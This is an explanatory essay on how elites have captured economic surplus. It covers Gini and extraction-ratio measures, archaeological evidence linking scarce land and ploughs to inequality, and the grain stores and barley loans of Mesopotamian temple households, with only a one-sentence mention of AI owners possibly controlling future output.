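# How elites gained control of economic surplus, from grain stores to enclosure, and whether AI could repeat it

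## Economic surplus and how its control is measured

Economic surplus is what a society produces beyond what its producers need to live and keep producing. In many societies, a small group of rulers, priests, landlords or company owners came to control most of the surplus. Historians and economists have studied how this happened in places such as the temple stores of Mesopotamia, the enclosed fields of England and the oil states of the twentieth century. If machines using artificial intelligence (AI) could do most paid work, they would greatly raise output, and their owners might control the extra.

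### A farm with something left over

If a family harvests 1,500 kilograms of grain a year, eats 1,000 and keeps 200 as seed, its surplus is 300. The family could use that surplus to eat better, feed another child or trade for pots. If someone else takes it, that is appropriation. A landlord may take the 300 kilograms as rent, a king as tax or a conqueror as tribute. Instead of taking grain, a lord may make the family work his own land for two months of the year. Here, an elite means the small group that decides what happens to the surplus of many such families.

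In economics, rent means any income from owning something scarce, as opposed to income from work. Suppose the landlord owns the only fertile field in the valley. He can charge close to the full 300 kilograms without doing any work, because the family would otherwise go hungry. Now suppose that equally good land is free across the river and nobody stops the family from going there. The landlord can then charge almost nothing, even though he still owns the same field.

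### Income, ownership and power

People who receive a large share of income also tend to own what produces it and to have the power to decide how it is used, so the three are easy to confuse. In Han China, around the start of the Common Era, they did not always go together. *A comparison of income inequality in the Roman and Chinese Han empires* (Alfani, Bolla and Scheidel, 2025) estimates that the richest 1% of the Han population received 26% of all income, against 19% in the Roman Empire at its height. Some of those Han incomes came with high office, which officials did not own as they would an estate. Property did not guarantee power either. At least six times, the dynasty forced wealthy provincial families to resettle in the capital region because it feared them as rivals.

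Even an emperor could lack the power to redirect the surplus. Wang Mang, a high official who took the throne in 9 CE, launched a reform to make land ownership more equal. It soon failed, largely because the great landowning families and their relatives among local officials resisted it.

Nearly all long-run figures on inequality measure income, and some measure wealth. None measures control of surplus directly, so readers have to infer it each time.

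### The Gini coefficient and its ceiling

The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one person has everything). It is the average income gap between all possible pairs of people, divided by twice the mean income. In a society of two classes, with equal incomes inside each class, the Gini equals the upper class's share of income minus its share of the population. If the upper class is 1% of the population and receives 41% of the income, the Gini is 0.40.

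No society can reach a Gini of 1, since everyone but the richest person would starve. In *Pre-Industrial Inequality*, Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson (2011) therefore measured how high the Gini could go if everyone outside the elite received bare subsistence and the elite took the rest. This maximum is low in very poor societies because little is left after subsistence. In their example, a society has 100 people, one of them rich, and each person needs 10 units to subsist. If total income is 1,050 units, the other 99 people need 990 and the rich person can take only 60, which gives a Gini of 0.047. If total income grows to 2,000, the rich person can take 1,010, and the Gini rises to 0.495.

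The general formula takes a few lines. Let mean income be α times subsistence and let the elite be a fraction ε of the population. The people outside the elite make up 1−ε of the population, and each receives 1/α of the mean income, so together they receive (1−ε)/α of all income. The elite has the remainder. Subtract the elite's population share, as in the shortcut above, and the highest possible Gini is

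G* = 1 − (1−ε)/α − ε = (1−ε)(α−1)/α

With a tiny elite, the maximum Gini is very nearly (α−1)/α, the share of surplus in total income, where α is mean income divided by subsistence income. The inequality possibility frontier plots this maximum against mean income. The extraction ratio is the actual Gini divided by the maximum. At α = 2 the maximum is about 0.50, so an actual Gini of 0.40 gives an extraction ratio of 80%. At α = 20 the maximum is 0.95, and the same Gini gives a ratio of about 42%.

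The extraction ratio equals the elite's share of the surplus only if everyone outside the elite has the same income, because inequality between a comfortable farmer and a poor labourer also raises the Gini. Alfani and colleagues estimate that Rome's extraction ratio was 69% and that elite households, about 1.5% of the total, had some 23% of all income. Physical subsistence took up a third of the average income, which leaves two thirds as surplus, so the elite had only about a third of the surplus. The rest went to soldiers, middling households and the many ordinary people who lived a little above subsistence.

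Growth also lowers the ratio, even when the division of income stays the same. In the example above, rich and poor alike became ten times richer between α = 2 and α = 20. Whether that counts as less extraction depends on whether the minimum in a rich country should stay at physical survival. In *The inequality possibility frontier*, Milanovic (2013) worked out a version in which the social minimum rises with average income, which lowers the ceiling for rich societies and so raises their ratios.

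### What the estimates show, and how weak they are

Milanovic and colleagues collected data for 28 pre-industrial societies, from the Roman Empire in 14 CE to British India in 1947. The average Gini was 0.46. For the modern countries on roughly the same territories it was 0.41, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The extraction ratios differ far more: 77% on average in the pre-industrial societies and 44% in their modern counterparts. A selection from their figures:

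| Society | Mean income, in multiples of subsistence | Actual Gini | Highest possible Gini | Extraction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire, 14 CE | 2.1 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 75% |
| England and Wales, 1290 | 2.1 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 69% |
| England and Wales, 1759 | 5.9 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 55% |
| Nueva España (colonial Mexico and nearby territory), c. 1790 | 2.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 106% |
| China, 1880 | 1.8 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 55% |
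| Tanzania, 2000 | 1.8 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 78% |
| Malaysia, 2001 | 26.0 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 50% |
| United States, 2000 | 77.7 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 40% |

England became more unequal between 1290 and 1759, but its extraction ratio fell because income grew faster than inequality. Tanzania has a lower Gini than Malaysia but a higher extraction ratio. China in 1880 shows that poor agrarian societies did not always have high extraction ratios. Milanovic and colleagues name rebellion and the cost of policing as reasons for rulers to extract less than the maximum possible.

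The evidence for all this is limited. Milanovic (2019) points out in *Income level and income inequality in the Euro-Mediterranean region, c. 14–700* that neither mean incomes nor measures of inequality are readily available for most of the past two millennia. (Archaeologists, who study even earlier periods, compute Ginis from things like house sizes and burials, according to Crema's *Toward multiscalar measures of inequality in archaeology*.) Of the 28 estimates, 18 come from social tables, which list classes with a guessed headcount and a guessed average income for each. The eight-line table for Byzantium around the year 1000 gives average incomes per head of 3.8 gold coins for farmers (52% of the population), 3.5 for tenants (37%) and 350 for the nobility (0.5%). It doesn't show how much incomes varied within each class.

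Leaving out income differences within each class can substantially lower estimates of inequality. *Inequality and growth in the very long run* (Modalsli, 2011) recalculated 25 of the tables with incomes spread out inside each class. Data on occupations in nine modern countries suggested that the spread within a group is often about as large as the group's average income. With a spread that large, Byzantium's Gini rises from 0.41 to 0.64, and China's in 1880 from 0.24 to 0.56. The peer-reviewed version, *Inequality in the very long run* (Modalsli, 2015), describes the usual method as having a "systematic downward bias".

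But the corrected Gini of 0.64 for Byzantium cannot be quite right either. It exceeds the ceiling of 0.44, so a great many people would have had to live for years on less than they needed to survive. When Modalsli recalculated the Ginis with nobody below subsistence, Byzantium's was one of the three that fell the most, though some inequality within classes seems to have remained. The ranking of the societies is more robust than their individual Ginis, since adding inequality within classes reversed the order of about one pair in ten.

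The highest ratios are the least trustworthy. The highest in the sample, 113% for Mughal India in 1750, comes from a table with four classes, and would be about 89% if everyone within a class earned the same. Nueva España's 106% comes from a table with three classes. Milanovic and colleagues give two possible explanations for ratios above 100%, measurement error and people living temporarily below subsistence. Having few classes does not in itself discredit an estimate. Green (2023), in *Estimating historical inequality from social tables*, reports no systematic relation between the number of classes and the estimated inequality across 108 such tables. However, lumping the poorest groups together can bias an estimate downwards, even where the differences among them are small.

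The ratios also depend on the subsistence minimum, which Milanovic and colleagues set at $300 a year in 1990 prices, though other scholars prefer $400. Alfani and colleagues' published ratios for Rome (69%) and Han China (80%) match the $300 minimum. With a minimum of $400, which the same article uses elsewhere as its unit for incomes, Rome's ratio would be about 83% and Han China's about 103%. The article compares the two empires, and Han China's ratio is higher with either minimum, but the exact percentages are too sensitive to this choice to be relied on.

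Modern Ginis come from household surveys, which capture differences between individual farmers that the older figures miss. If the older figures are therefore too low, past societies were probably more unequal than their modern successors, not similar to them. The same correction would widen the gap in extraction ratios, so the finding about extraction ratios is safer than the finding that inequality was similar.

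### Four questions to ask of each case

Even a good extraction ratio doesn't show how an elite gained its position or what could have dislodged it. To learn that, we can ask four questions about every case.

1. **Can anyone measure, store and seize the product?** A collector has to know roughly how much there is, and the goods have to survive the journey. The Han land tax was one-thirtieth of the *presumed* yield, a method that works only where officials can form a fair idea of the harvest. Both the Han and the Romans held regular censuses to learn how many taxpayers they had and what each district could pay.

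2. **Does an asset that someone can own limit production?** In the valley with one good field, the owner of the field is in a position to take the surplus. Where fields are plentiful and hands are scarce, a title to land is worth little, and anyone who wants the surplus needs some hold over the people.

3. **Can producers leave, refuse or revolt?** What a family could get elsewhere sets a limit on what a landlord can demand. Revolt is harder to pin down. Alfani and colleagues point out that the Aztec provinces under the heaviest extraction were the ones that rebelled and sided with the Spaniards. They also suspect that high extraction left parts of Han China less able to withstand the famines and floods that historians usually blame for the peasant risings under Wang Mang. For wars since 1960, Milanovic found that civil conflicts lasted longer and killed more people where the extraction ratio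 was higher. These are associations, and war can itself impoverish a country and so raise the ratio.

4. **Do those in control need the producers as workers, taxpayers or soldiers?** Rome kept about 380,000 men under arms and spent some two thirds of its public budget on the military. A legionary's household had about three quarters more income per head than the largest group of commoners, and army pay moved money from rich inner provinces to poorer frontier ones. The Han of 2 CE faced no comparable enemy and conscripted troops when they needed them. More of their spending went to a large bureaucracy, whose best-paid members sat mostly around the capital.

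The answers are matters of degree and can change within a single case. For example, a frontier may close, or a ruler who once needed conscripts may become able to hire foreign soldiers.

They also supply a test for historical comparison. A mechanism carries over from one setting to another only if the conditions that made it work hold again, however similar the two settings look. A man who fences off a valley looks like a landlord, but he will collect hardly any rent if good land lies free a day's walk away. Conversely, something that looks nothing like a field can earn its owner a landlord's income if production depends on it, it is scarce, and the law or a guard keeps others away.

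## Ploughs, scarce land and inherited wealth in early farming societies

People in western Eurasia (here Europe, the Mediterranean lands and Mesopotamia) began to farm more than ten thousand years ago, but high and lasting inequality came at least four thousand years later. In *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality*, Bowles and Fochesato (2024) try to explain the delay.

The first farmers probably got no more calories from an hour's work than hunter-gatherers did, and they tended to be smaller and less healthy. This casts doubt on the theory, put forward by Lewis Henry Morgan and Friedrich Engels in the late nineteenth century, that farming produced a surplus which led to high inequality. Even if farming had made work more productive, farmers could have worked less instead of producing a surplus. Cereals are easy to store and tax, but they can't explain the timing either, since people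 had grown them for millennia before inequality rose.

### Houses, stores, land and graves

To date the change, Bowles and Fochesato gathered 185 Gini coefficients of material wealth, from the end of the last Ice Age to the Roman Empire. The estimates are based on the size of houses and storage areas, landholdings, and the value of goods buried with the dead. These measures are not directly comparable (grave goods, for instance, are usually more unequal than houses), so they scaled all four to a common standard. They converted data on individual graves into household estimates by hypothetically pairing men and women, and corrected for small samples and differences in population size. They also allowed for people with no wealth, whom most of the records leave out.

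| Type of society | Estimates | Mean Gini of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers | 4 | 0.31 |
| Labour-limited farmers, no state | 90 | 0.36 |
| Land-limited societies, no state | 16 | 0.58 |
| Early "proto-states" | 45 | 0.71 |
| Later states without large-scale slavery, 300 BCE to 2000 CE | 182 | 0.70 |

(The last row is a separate set of estimates that serves as a benchmark. Wealth is usually more unequal than income, so these figures are not comparable with the income Ginis for Rome or Byzantium.)

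An extra worker is worth a lot compared with an extra field in a labour-limited society, and little in a land-limited one, where "land" can mean any scarce asset that people can own and pass on. Bowles and Fochesato shuffled the group labels 10,000 times to test whether the differences between the groups could be due to chance. A gap as large as the one between hunter-gatherers and hoe farmers appeared in 24% of the shuffles, so farming itself may have made no difference. A gap as large as the one between labour-limited and land-limited societies appeared in about one shuffle in 10,000.

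### How farming villages stayed equal

Bowles and Fochesato doubt that early villages were equal only because nobody had thought of accumulating wealth. They borrow the phrase "aggressively egalitarian" from the archaeologist Ian Hodder, who led excavations at Çatalhöyük, a large farming village in what is now Turkey. Its people buried their dead under house floors, often with little regard to biological kinship, and removed skulls and stored them together. They probably shared the meat of large animals at feasts, while each household kept its own grain.

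The most telling evidence is that villagers deliberately smashed large millstones when they abandoned a house, long before the stones had worn out. A large millstone would have made a fine inheritance, since it could last a century or more and only about 30% of households had one. Some came from boulders 35 kilometres away. After 6500 BCE, as households began to keep their own sheep and cattle, the village's Gini coefficient rose from about 0.21 to 0.50. Around that time, one of the most elaborate houses burned down with its tools and stores inside. The fire may have been an accident, or neighbours may have set it to reduce a rich household's wealth and standing.

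Bowles and Fochesato also use a computer simulation to show how such a culture could last a long time and occasionally fail. It has 600 people in groups of 20, and each person follows one of three strategies. "Sharers" split what they have and give way to anyone who demands all of it, "grabbers" demand all of it, and "civics" share but band together against grabbers. Where civics are common, a lone grabber loses. But once grabbers are gone, civics and sharers behave identically and do equally well, so the number of civics can dwindle by chance until grabbers get in again. Grabbers waste output by fighting each other, and a group full of them tends to lose to a group of civics. In 9,000 simulated years, the Gini of one typical group rose above 0.5 three times and fell back each time. The simulation shows only that this pattern is possible, since its designers included civics from the start.

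In the real exceptions, the way to get rich was through an asset that most households could not afford. At Provadia, near the Black Sea, people made salt in large ovens from about 5400 to 4200 BCE and traded it across the Balkans. Some of the dead there had unusually rich graves, until the brine springs dried up and everyone left. Among the Chumash, who lived on islands off southern California, a small elite of families that could afford ocean-going canoes emerged after 1150 CE. A period of poor fishing had left the islanders largely dependent on making beads, which they could sell only on the mainland.

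### What the ox-drawn plough changed

In Bowles and Fochesato's account, the plough made wealth inequality widespread, where before it had arisen from local accidents. With an ox team, a household could prepare between two and fifteen times as much land as with hoes. But a team needed long training, and in Mesopotamia it ate as much barley as a farmer set aside for seed. It was worth keeping only on five hectares or more, which put it out of reach of most households. Some could still manage it, since even at Çatalhöyük the richest household had about three times the average wealth.

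Suppose one household in a village of hoe farmers buys two oxen to pull a plough. An extra field is now worth more to it than to a neighbour with a hoe, so both can gain if the neighbour trades a field for something else, and nobody has to use force. As others copy the first household, land within walking distance of the village becomes scarce. Ploughing also lets a household sow more than it can harvest, so it needs hired workers for a few weeks a year, and the neighbours who gave up their fields need the work. They could refuse and keep hoeing, but on worse or more distant land.

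There is a puzzle here. If each worker farms more land, an extra hectare should be worth less to him. The formula that Bowles and Fochesato use shows why it can be worth more:

Q = B(m + T)^φ (x + L)^(1−φ)

Q is the harvest, T the land in hectares and L the labour. Manure, m, counts as the extra land it would replace, and the oxen's work, x, counts as the labour it would replace. B stands for general productivity, and φ, which lies between 0 and 1, for the importance of land. The value of one more hectare, measured against one more unit of labour, is then

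φ/(1−φ) × (x + L)/(m + T)

If a household has 10 units of labour, one hectare, and manure worth another hectare, the second fraction is 10/2, or 5. If it spread the same labour over five unmanured hectares, the fraction would fall to 2, and more land would be less useful. With oxen that do the work of another 40 units of labour, the fraction would be 50/5, or 10. Land would then be worth twice as much as it was at first, although the household would be farming five times as much of it.

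The importance of land, φ, seems to have risen as well. Nobody can measure it for prehistoric farms, so Bowles and Fochesato use data from recent ones. Among hoe farmers in the Gambia in the 1940s, 1% more land raised output by about 0.11%. On Indian cereal farms in the 1950s, the figure was 0.68%. In the formula, that difference alone would make land about 17 times as valuable relative to labour, a much larger effect than the oxen have in the example. The argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that ancient hoe and plough farms differed as these modern ones do.

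### Luck and inheritance

How unequal a society is in the long run depends on how hard luck hits each generation and on how much of the result passes to the children. Bowles and Fochesato put this into a simple model, in which all wealth is in logarithms:

child's wealth = β × parents' wealth + (1−β) × average wealth + shock

The shock is anything unrelated to the parents' wealth, such as a good harvest, a theft or a cattle disease. β measures the link between generations. At β = 0.5, parents who are 10% richer have children who are about 5% richer on average. Now let V be the variance of log wealth, a measure of how widely wealth is spread, and let σ² be the variance of the shocks. The next generation inherits a spread of β²V and adds σ² of its own. In the long run the spread stops changing, so V = β²V + σ², which gives

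V = σ²/(1 − β²)

The estimates of β come from *Intergenerational wealth transmission and the dynamics of inequality in small-scale societies* (2009), in which Monique Borgerhoff Mulder, Samuel Bowles and colleagues compared the wealth of parents and their adult children. The mean for material wealth was 0.476, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.65. At that mean, inheritance multiplies the variance caused by shocks by about 1.29. If β were 0.8, the multiplier would be about 2.8. If β were 1 or higher, the variance would grow without limit.

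The average combines very different values. For hoe farmers β was only about 0.09, which gives a multiplier of 1.01, so almost all of the inequality comes from luck within the living generation. For plough farmers and herders β was about 0.6, which gives a multiplier of 1.58. Inheritance customs help to explain the difference. In more than two thirds of 83 hoe-farming societies that anthropologists have described, children do not inherit from their own parents, and the property typically goes back to the wider lineage. Physical strength and knowledge of the soil are also harder to pass on than land.

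If ancient farmers resembled these recent ones, though, stronger inheritance accounts for only about 35% of the difference in inequality between labour-limited and land-limited societies. Larger shocks account for 52%, and the combination of the two for the rest. Bowles and Fochesato suggest that shocks hurt plough farmers more because they relied on fewer kinds of food, lived closer together with their animals and shared less with neighbours. But they did not measure any shocks. They inferred the 52% from what was needed to fit the Ginis after allowing for inheritance.

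### Why the gap lasted

Inequality in land-limited villages could still have ended, as it did at Provadia. Bowles and Fochesato think political power prevented this. From about 4200 BCE, rulers with palaces and officials appeared in Mesopotamia. Bowles and Fochesato call these polities proto-states because the rulers had no monopoly on force and had to bargain with assemblies and clan heads. Even so, the rulers made it harder for neighbours or raiders to take or burn what the rich owned. Slavery later made labour itself inheritable property, and the Roman slave economies had a mean wealth Gini of about 0.8.

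In Bowles and Fochesato's data, inequality rises before even the proto-states appear. This order matters because other scholars have proposed that an elite first forced people to settle and farm. It is harder to say how much the proto-states then added to inequality, because all 45 were land-limited. Without a labour-limited state for comparison, nobody can separate the effect of rule from the effect of scarce land.

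### The same question worldwide

Much larger samples have since become available through the Global Dynamics of Inequality (GINI) project, an international database of house sizes from archaeological sites. Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) used it to compare more than 1,100 sites and 47,000 homes over more than 10,000 years in *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*. They dated each site relative to when farming became common in its area. The mean Gini was 0.22 before that time, 0.25 in the first 1,500 years of farming, 0.33 in the next 1,500 years, and 0.37 after 4,500 years.

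Kohler and colleagues find that inequality began to climb roughly 1,500 years after farming started, while Bowles and Fochesato find a lag of four millennia in western Eurasia. The second lag is longer partly because it runs until inequality reached levels like those of later states.

Kohler and colleagues found that, when they held a site's other features constant, land-limited production and a high place in a settlement hierarchy both went with a higher Gini. In such a hierarchy, villages answer to a town and towns to a capital. Homes in settlements at the top were more unequal than homes in those at the bottom, by about 0.10 on the Gini scale. Small places outside any hierarchy stayed near 0.25, even thousands of years after farming began. Kohler and colleagues suggest that taxes and trade flowed to the top settlements, and that people who moved there left behind the neighbours who had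 once made them share.

The plough itself is less consistently linked to inequality in this analysis. In the first 1,500 years of farming, sites with ploughing animals had clearly higher Gini coefficients. Across all periods and regions, they had slightly lower ones, but confidence in that result is low. These findings could still be consistent with Bowles and Fochesato. If ploughs raise inequality by making land scarce, a calculation that holds land scarcity constant removes much of their effect.

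A companion paper on land use, *Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality* (Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), separates the effect of scarce land from that of the plough. It found a mean Gini of 0.24 at 734 labour-limited sites and 0.39 at 442 land-limited ones. The difference also appears in the Americas, where no animal pulled a plough. People there made more farmland by building terraces, drains and irrigation canals, which took a great deal of labour and created valuable property. These systems were less durable than those with oxen, and inequality in the western hemisphere eventually declined. Exceptions to the pattern of higher inequality where land was scarce include Teotihuacan in Mexico and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus valley, large cities with fairly equal housing, possibly because they were governed collectively.

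Using the same database, Ortman, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) found in *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality* that a society's size and productivity explain only a small part of its inequality. On average, inequality grew independently of productivity. Kohler and colleagues see inequality and productivity rising together in most regions over very long periods, but they agree that the link is erratic over shorter ones. This is a further reason to doubt Morgan and Engels, because a larger surplus made more inequality possible but did not reliably produce it.

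### Doubts about houses, missing people and causes

Most of this evidence comes from floor plans. A big house may mean a rich family, or just a large one. Ortman and colleagues argue that before industry, house size tracked income fairly well and understated differences in wealth. One of their reasons is that a settlement with twice as many houses had about 2.2 times the total floor area, and incomes grow with the size of modern cities at nearly the same rate. This evidence is indirect, because a pattern across settlements can't show that the richer of two neighbours had the larger house. Where land and herds mattered most, more wealth lay outside the house, so house sizes probably understate the gap between land-limited and labour-limited societies, and correcting for this would strengthen the main finding.

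People who owned nothing are a bigger problem. Servants often lived in their masters' houses, and the homes of enslaved people are hard to find. Kohler and colleagues had to leave slavery out of their analysis because the records were too patchy. In an example from Bowles and Fochesato, one owner has ten units of land, ten households have one unit each, and nineteen enslaved people have none. The Gini for land is 0.78, but it drops to 0.41 if the nineteen enslaved people are left out.

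Bowles and Fochesato try to account for people missing from the archaeological record, but their figures then depend heavily on the corrections. At Mezin, a settlement of mammoth hunters on the Russian Plain, they adjust the Gini for house size from 0.31 to 0.51. They report that the 95% confidence interval around an archaeological Gini spans 0.38 on average, wider than the gap of 0.22 between their labour-limited and land-limited groups. Averages over many sites are more reliable than any single estimate, but only if the errors are random. Bowles and Fochesato regard much of their account as plausible conjecture.

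It is also uncertain what caused what. Bogaard and colleagues note that Neolithic farmers in western Asia and Europe already used cattle for pulling, either on small, carefully tended plots or on large ones, depending on social and political conditions, so the technique alone did not determine the outcome. Powerful people may have been the ones able to assemble large fields and keep specialised plough teams, in which case inequality helped create land-limited farming as well as resulting from it. The same applies to terraces in the Andes, some of which the Inka state built with forced labour. Kohler and colleagues raise a similar question about settlement hierarchies, which may have produced inequality or grown out of it. The studies are also not independent checks on one another, because Bogaard helped Bowles and Fochesato develop the plough argument, and she and Fochesato co-authored both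 the worldwide analysis and the land-use paper.

The best evidence would come from a single place that changed from a labour-limited economy to a land-limited one. People left Çatalhöyük before any such change was complete. The upper Mun Valley in Thailand comes closer, with graves that cover more than two thousand years. Some families there grew rich in the Bronze Age by controlling a trade route for copper and marine shells. After about eight generations bronze probably became easier to get, people went back to living on rain-fed rice, and the rich graves disappeared. Much later the monsoon weakened, farmers had to irrigate, and good land became scarce. Inequality rose again, and this time a state followed. The valley's nine labour-limited sites have a mean Gini of 0.33, and its five land-limited sites have a mean of 0.46.

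## Temple and palace grain stores in Mesopotamia

Floor plans and graves can show that one household was richer than another, but not who handed grain over to whom. The oldest detailed evidence of such transfers comes from southern Mesopotamia, in what is now Iraq, where scribes began writing on clay around 3300 BCE. Most of their surviving tablets from the next thousand years or so are business records of large temple and palace households.

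The best-known early archive comes from Girsu, the capital of Lagash, a Sumerian city-state of about 3,000 square kilometres. It consists of some 1,800 tablets, nearly all from about 2337 to 2315 BCE. According to Schrakamp's *Irrigation in 3rd Millennium Southern Mesopotamia*, they belonged to the household of the ruler's wife, which had at least 9,000 hectares of land and employed about 1,200 people in farming, herding, fishing and crafts. Officially, the gods owned all of this and the ruler was only their steward, but the ruler's family decided what happened to the surplus.

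### From the field to the ration

Southern Mesopotamia gets too little rain to grow barley without irrigation. Farmers sowed in October or November and harvested in April or May, when the rivers were at their highest and a flood could destroy the crop. In Lagash, the ruler used labourers supplied by the temples to dig the main canals, and the temples maintained the smaller dikes and channels along their own fields.

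The clearest figures for a single field date from almost three centuries later, when Lagash was a province of the kingdom of the Third Dynasty of Ur. *Institutional Lending Practices in the Ur III Period (ca. 2110–2003 BCE)* (Notizia, 2022) describes how temple households there divided their land into units, each run by a cultivator with a plough team and two ox drivers. A small unit had about 39 hectares under crops, which produced roughly 41,000 litres of barley at the province's average yield. Seed, fodder and hired labour took 5,400 litres, and a cultivator at one large temple received about 3,000 litres a year, which he probably shared with his drivers. That left about 33,000 litres, or about 80% of the harvest.

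Not all of this was surplus, because the household also had to support other labourers, craft workers and officials. Still, scholars estimate that more than half of the barley from such land in the province went to the crown as tax. Paulette (2015), in *Grain Storage and the Moral Economy in Mesopotamia (3000–2000 BC)*, warns against calling everything that institutions collected "surplus", because they may have taken grain that the producers needed.

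Households also leased out some of their land. *Two Old Akkadian administrative tablets from Danish auctioneer Bruun Rasmussen* includes an account of rents or crop shares that tenants owed at harvest, which totalled about 3,160 litres, a little over two tonnes. The account dates from the period between the Girsu archive and the Third Dynasty.

Boats carried much of the barley from the threshing floors to the stores. The Girsu archive mentions at least 30 storehouses, about half of them for grain alone. Officials seem to have estimated how much a heap contained by measuring its depth with a stick, which also let them divide it between several claimants. Barley was easy to measure, and it kept long enough to be worth collecting.

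The household gave out some of the grain as rations. One of the Girsu tablets, described by Google Arts & Culture, lists barley for about 200 workmen and their children under Urukagina, the last ruler in the archive. Adults received 30 or 40 sila a month and children 20. A sila was about a litre, so the larger ration came to roughly 0.8 kilograms a day, which gave one working adult enough energy but left little to trade. The household also gave out oil, wool and vegetables, and allotted many of its dependants a plot to farm for themselves.

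### What written accounts added

A village headman can remember which neighbours owe him grain, but nobody could have kept track of 1,200 people and 30 storehouses from memory. Memories are also easy to dispute, while a written record fixed the amount of grain and the person responsible for it.

For barley loans under the Third Dynasty of Ur, a scribe recorded the quantity, the store it came from, the officials who paid it out and received it, and the month and year. He wrapped the tablet in a clay envelope and repeated the details on the outside, and the receiving official rolled his seal over it. Nobody could alter the inner text without breaking the envelope. The official who had paid out the barley kept the tablet until it went to the central accounting office in Girsu, so the proof of the debt stayed with the lender.

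Scribes combined such receipts into balanced accounts, which compared what an official had received with what he had delivered. Any shortfall could then stay on record as his debt after the harvest. Maiocchi and Visicato, in *Administration at Girsu in Gudea's Time*, translate a tablet from about two centuries after Urukagina that seems to list eight shekels of metal as the arrears of a man named Dagila, although they mark the reading as uncertain. Scribes also used barley as a unit of account. By converting wool, silver and days of work into litres of barley, they could compare what a team of workers had produced with what it had eaten.

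Written records could not enforce a claim by themselves. Sallaberger (2018), in *Festival Provisions in Early Bronze Age Mesopotamia*, notes that the records normally name individuals where we would expect an office, and that the head of a temple was personally liable for the whole organisation. He also concludes that the "festival provisions" rulers collected were a kind of tax. Everyone important could see who had brought his share. One year, officials brought 29 sheep to the rites for a dead ruler at the festival of the goddess Bau, but the participants slaughtered only two. A tablet from the same year records that an official branded 25 sheep from the festival and handed them to a shepherd of the household.

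### How much the temples owned

Anton Deimel, who published a study of the Girsu tablets in 1931, held that the temples owned practically all the land. Until the 1950s many scholars accepted some version of this and wrote of Sumerian "temple-cities". *The Origins of the “Temple-Economy”* (1983) criticizes Deimel for treating his reconstruction as valid for all of Mesopotamia throughout its history. Research after Deimel's by Ignace Gelb and Igor Diakonoff found that private owners, clans and extended families also held land and produced a large part of the region's output in the third millennium.

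Sale contracts are the most direct evidence against Deimel, since private people could hardly have sold fields if temples owned them all. *Messengers from Šuruppak* reports that people at Shuruppak, a city north-west of Lagash, traded land and houses, mostly for copper. A tablet in *Third Millennium Cuneiform Texts in a Swedish Private Collection* records the sale of a field of about 0.7 hectares. The buyer paid barley in three parts, called the price, the additional payment and the gift. He also gave two garments, some wool, 60 loaves of bread, soup and dried fish. Contracts like these prove that a land market existed, but we can't tell from them what share of the land was private.

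The size of the Girsu household doesn't show how much of Lagash's farmland the temples held. Its 9,000 hectares were only 3% of the state's area, but other temples had estates too, and much of the state was marsh or pasture.

The surviving tablets make institutions seem more important than they were. Temples and palaces needed written records, while a family that farmed its own field and settled debts by word of mouth left none. Excavators have also concentrated on large public buildings. Notizia notes that nobody has systematically excavated a residential quarter from the Third Dynasty in southern Babylonia, so very little is known about the private economy there. The number of temple tablets therefore cannot be used to estimate how much land the temples had.

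The usual name for the Girsu household, the "temple of Bau", is disputed. It was called the "woman's quarter" until Urukagina renamed it the "house of Bau" as part of his reforms. Sallaberger considers the name misleading. Bau probably had no temple building of her own, only a room or wing in the temple of her husband Ningirsu, and no temple head for her appears in the tablets. The ruler's wife ran the household before and after the name changed. Schrakamp treats it as a typical temple household but adds that the palace stood above the temples and interfered in their affairs. Deimel's main evidence for the power of temples may therefore be the accounts of a ruling family.

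*The Origins of the “Temple-Economy”* takes a position between Deimel's and that of his critics. It suggests that temples gathered, stored and moved a much larger share of goods than they produced, while private landowners grew a great deal but could accumulate or trade only a small part of it. If this is right, an elite could control much of the surplus without owning most of the land. Later evidence from Umma, the province next to Lagash, fits this view. The historian Piotr Steinkeller has identified at least 85 hamlets and small villages there, many of them little more than a threshing floor, a silo and perhaps a few houses. Grain went from these settlements to the towns. But nobody has enough data to measure the share of all goods that passed through institutions, so the suggestion remains a plausible guess.

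It is equally unclear how temples first acquired their land. Gelb thought that villages and clans lost control of it once a centralised state had formed. Diakonoff thought that temple estates had gradually absorbed communal land by the end of the fourth millennium at the latest. These rough dates do not explain why the communities gave up the land.

### Barley loans, bondage and cancelled debts

A family could lose its independence through debt. Private lenders commonly charged interest of a third on barley. Suppose a family borrows 300 litres and owes 400 at the harvest, but can spare only 100. It still owes 300, which becomes 400 again a year later. The family can hand over 100 litres every year without reducing the debt, as if it were renting its own field. After a worse harvest the debt grows, and the lender may demand that the debtor or one of his children work for him, an arrangement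 called debt bondage. Aage Westenholz, whom Paulette quotes, argued that a series of bad years would force farming families to sell themselves into slavery, and that only large institutions could store enough grain to get through.

Institutions also lent barley, but usually without interest. More than 400 tablets from the province of Girsu under the Third Dynasty record or mention such loans, and almost as many survive from Umma. The tablets normally specify no penalty or repayment date. In one year, the temple household of the goddess Nanshe borrowed 60 litres for each of 144 labourers, 240 for each of 25 cultivators and 180 for each of five managers. These 174 people made up more than half of the temple's permanent farm staff. A second tablet from that year lists the same numbers of people and the same amounts. It could record another stage of the same transaction, but Notizia is convinced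 that the group borrowed twice.

Loans from one silo that could hold at least 268,000 litres came to about 131,000 litres in a single year. Notizia argues that the system was meant to use grain before it spoiled, help dependants in need, and protect the workforce from local crop failures. In central Babylonia, where temples were smaller and could not support all their people, private moneylenders appear more often in the records. Institutional loans may have kept people in the south away from moneylenders, but the lack of private archives from there could also explain the difference.

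The loans look less generous in the context of the whole arrangement. Sixty litres would have lasted a labourer six to eight weeks at the ration rates of the older Girsu archive. Staff of the Nanshe temple needed loans in at least five years out of six, so the loans seem to have covered pay that regularly ran out rather than provided relief after a disaster. The workers had helped to grow the grain they borrowed, and the crown was meanwhile taking more than half of the province's barley from temple land.

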